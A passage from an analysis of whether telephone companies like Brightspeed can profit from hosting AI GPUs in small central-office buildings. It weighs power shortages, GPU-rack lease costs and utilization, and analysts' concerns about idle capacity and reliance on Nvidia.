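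Supporters of small sites can fairly argue that the earlier failures no longer tell us much. Edge computing offered slightly faster responses when large cloud data centers had plenty of room. In 2026, AI companies are short of power and servers, and a large new site can wait years for a grid connection. A customer that can't get space on a large campus might accept a telephone building even if it is far from users. This argument suits Brightspeed better than the one about faster responses, and it is supported by reports that Anthropic and other companies are interested in small pockets of power.

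But the argument only works where power is available. If a building needs a new substation transformer, it loses most of its speed advantage. The shortage also has to last long enough for the investment to pay off, since a typical lease on the chips would run five years. If new campuses opened in the third year, customers could move to those cheaper sites and leave the small ones half empty.

Idle time would quickly cancel any savings from using an old building. On the earlier estimates, a Vera Rubin rack in finished space would cost about $2.55 million a year for the lease, electricity and rent. That is about $4 an hour for each of its 72 GPUs if customers pay for every hour, and about $8 if they pay for only half. Free space would cut the total by 16 percent, so customers would have to pay for 84 percent of the hours on a rack in a free building to match the cost per paid hour of a fully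 used rack in a rented one.

ABI Research accepts that AI gives edge computing a more believable source of demand than before, but warns that GPUs spread over many sites could still sit unused. It recommends that telephone companies fill a few regional sites first, as AT&T is doing, and then expand. Suman Kanuganti, who runs Personal AI, also doubts that GPUs at the edge will become a major business for telephone companies, even though Nvidia uses his company's software to promote AI grids.

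Analysts also worry about dependence on Nvidia, which supplies both the chips and the overall design for AI grids. ABI Research warns that telephone companies that hand over control of the software could end up only hosting other companies' GPUs. Washburn points out that the system can't yet send overflow work to an outside cloud, so an operator whose sites were full would need a separate arrangement. Brightspeed would depend less on Nvidia if it only rented out rooms, because a room with a strong power-grid connection could also suit a tenant that uses another company's chips.
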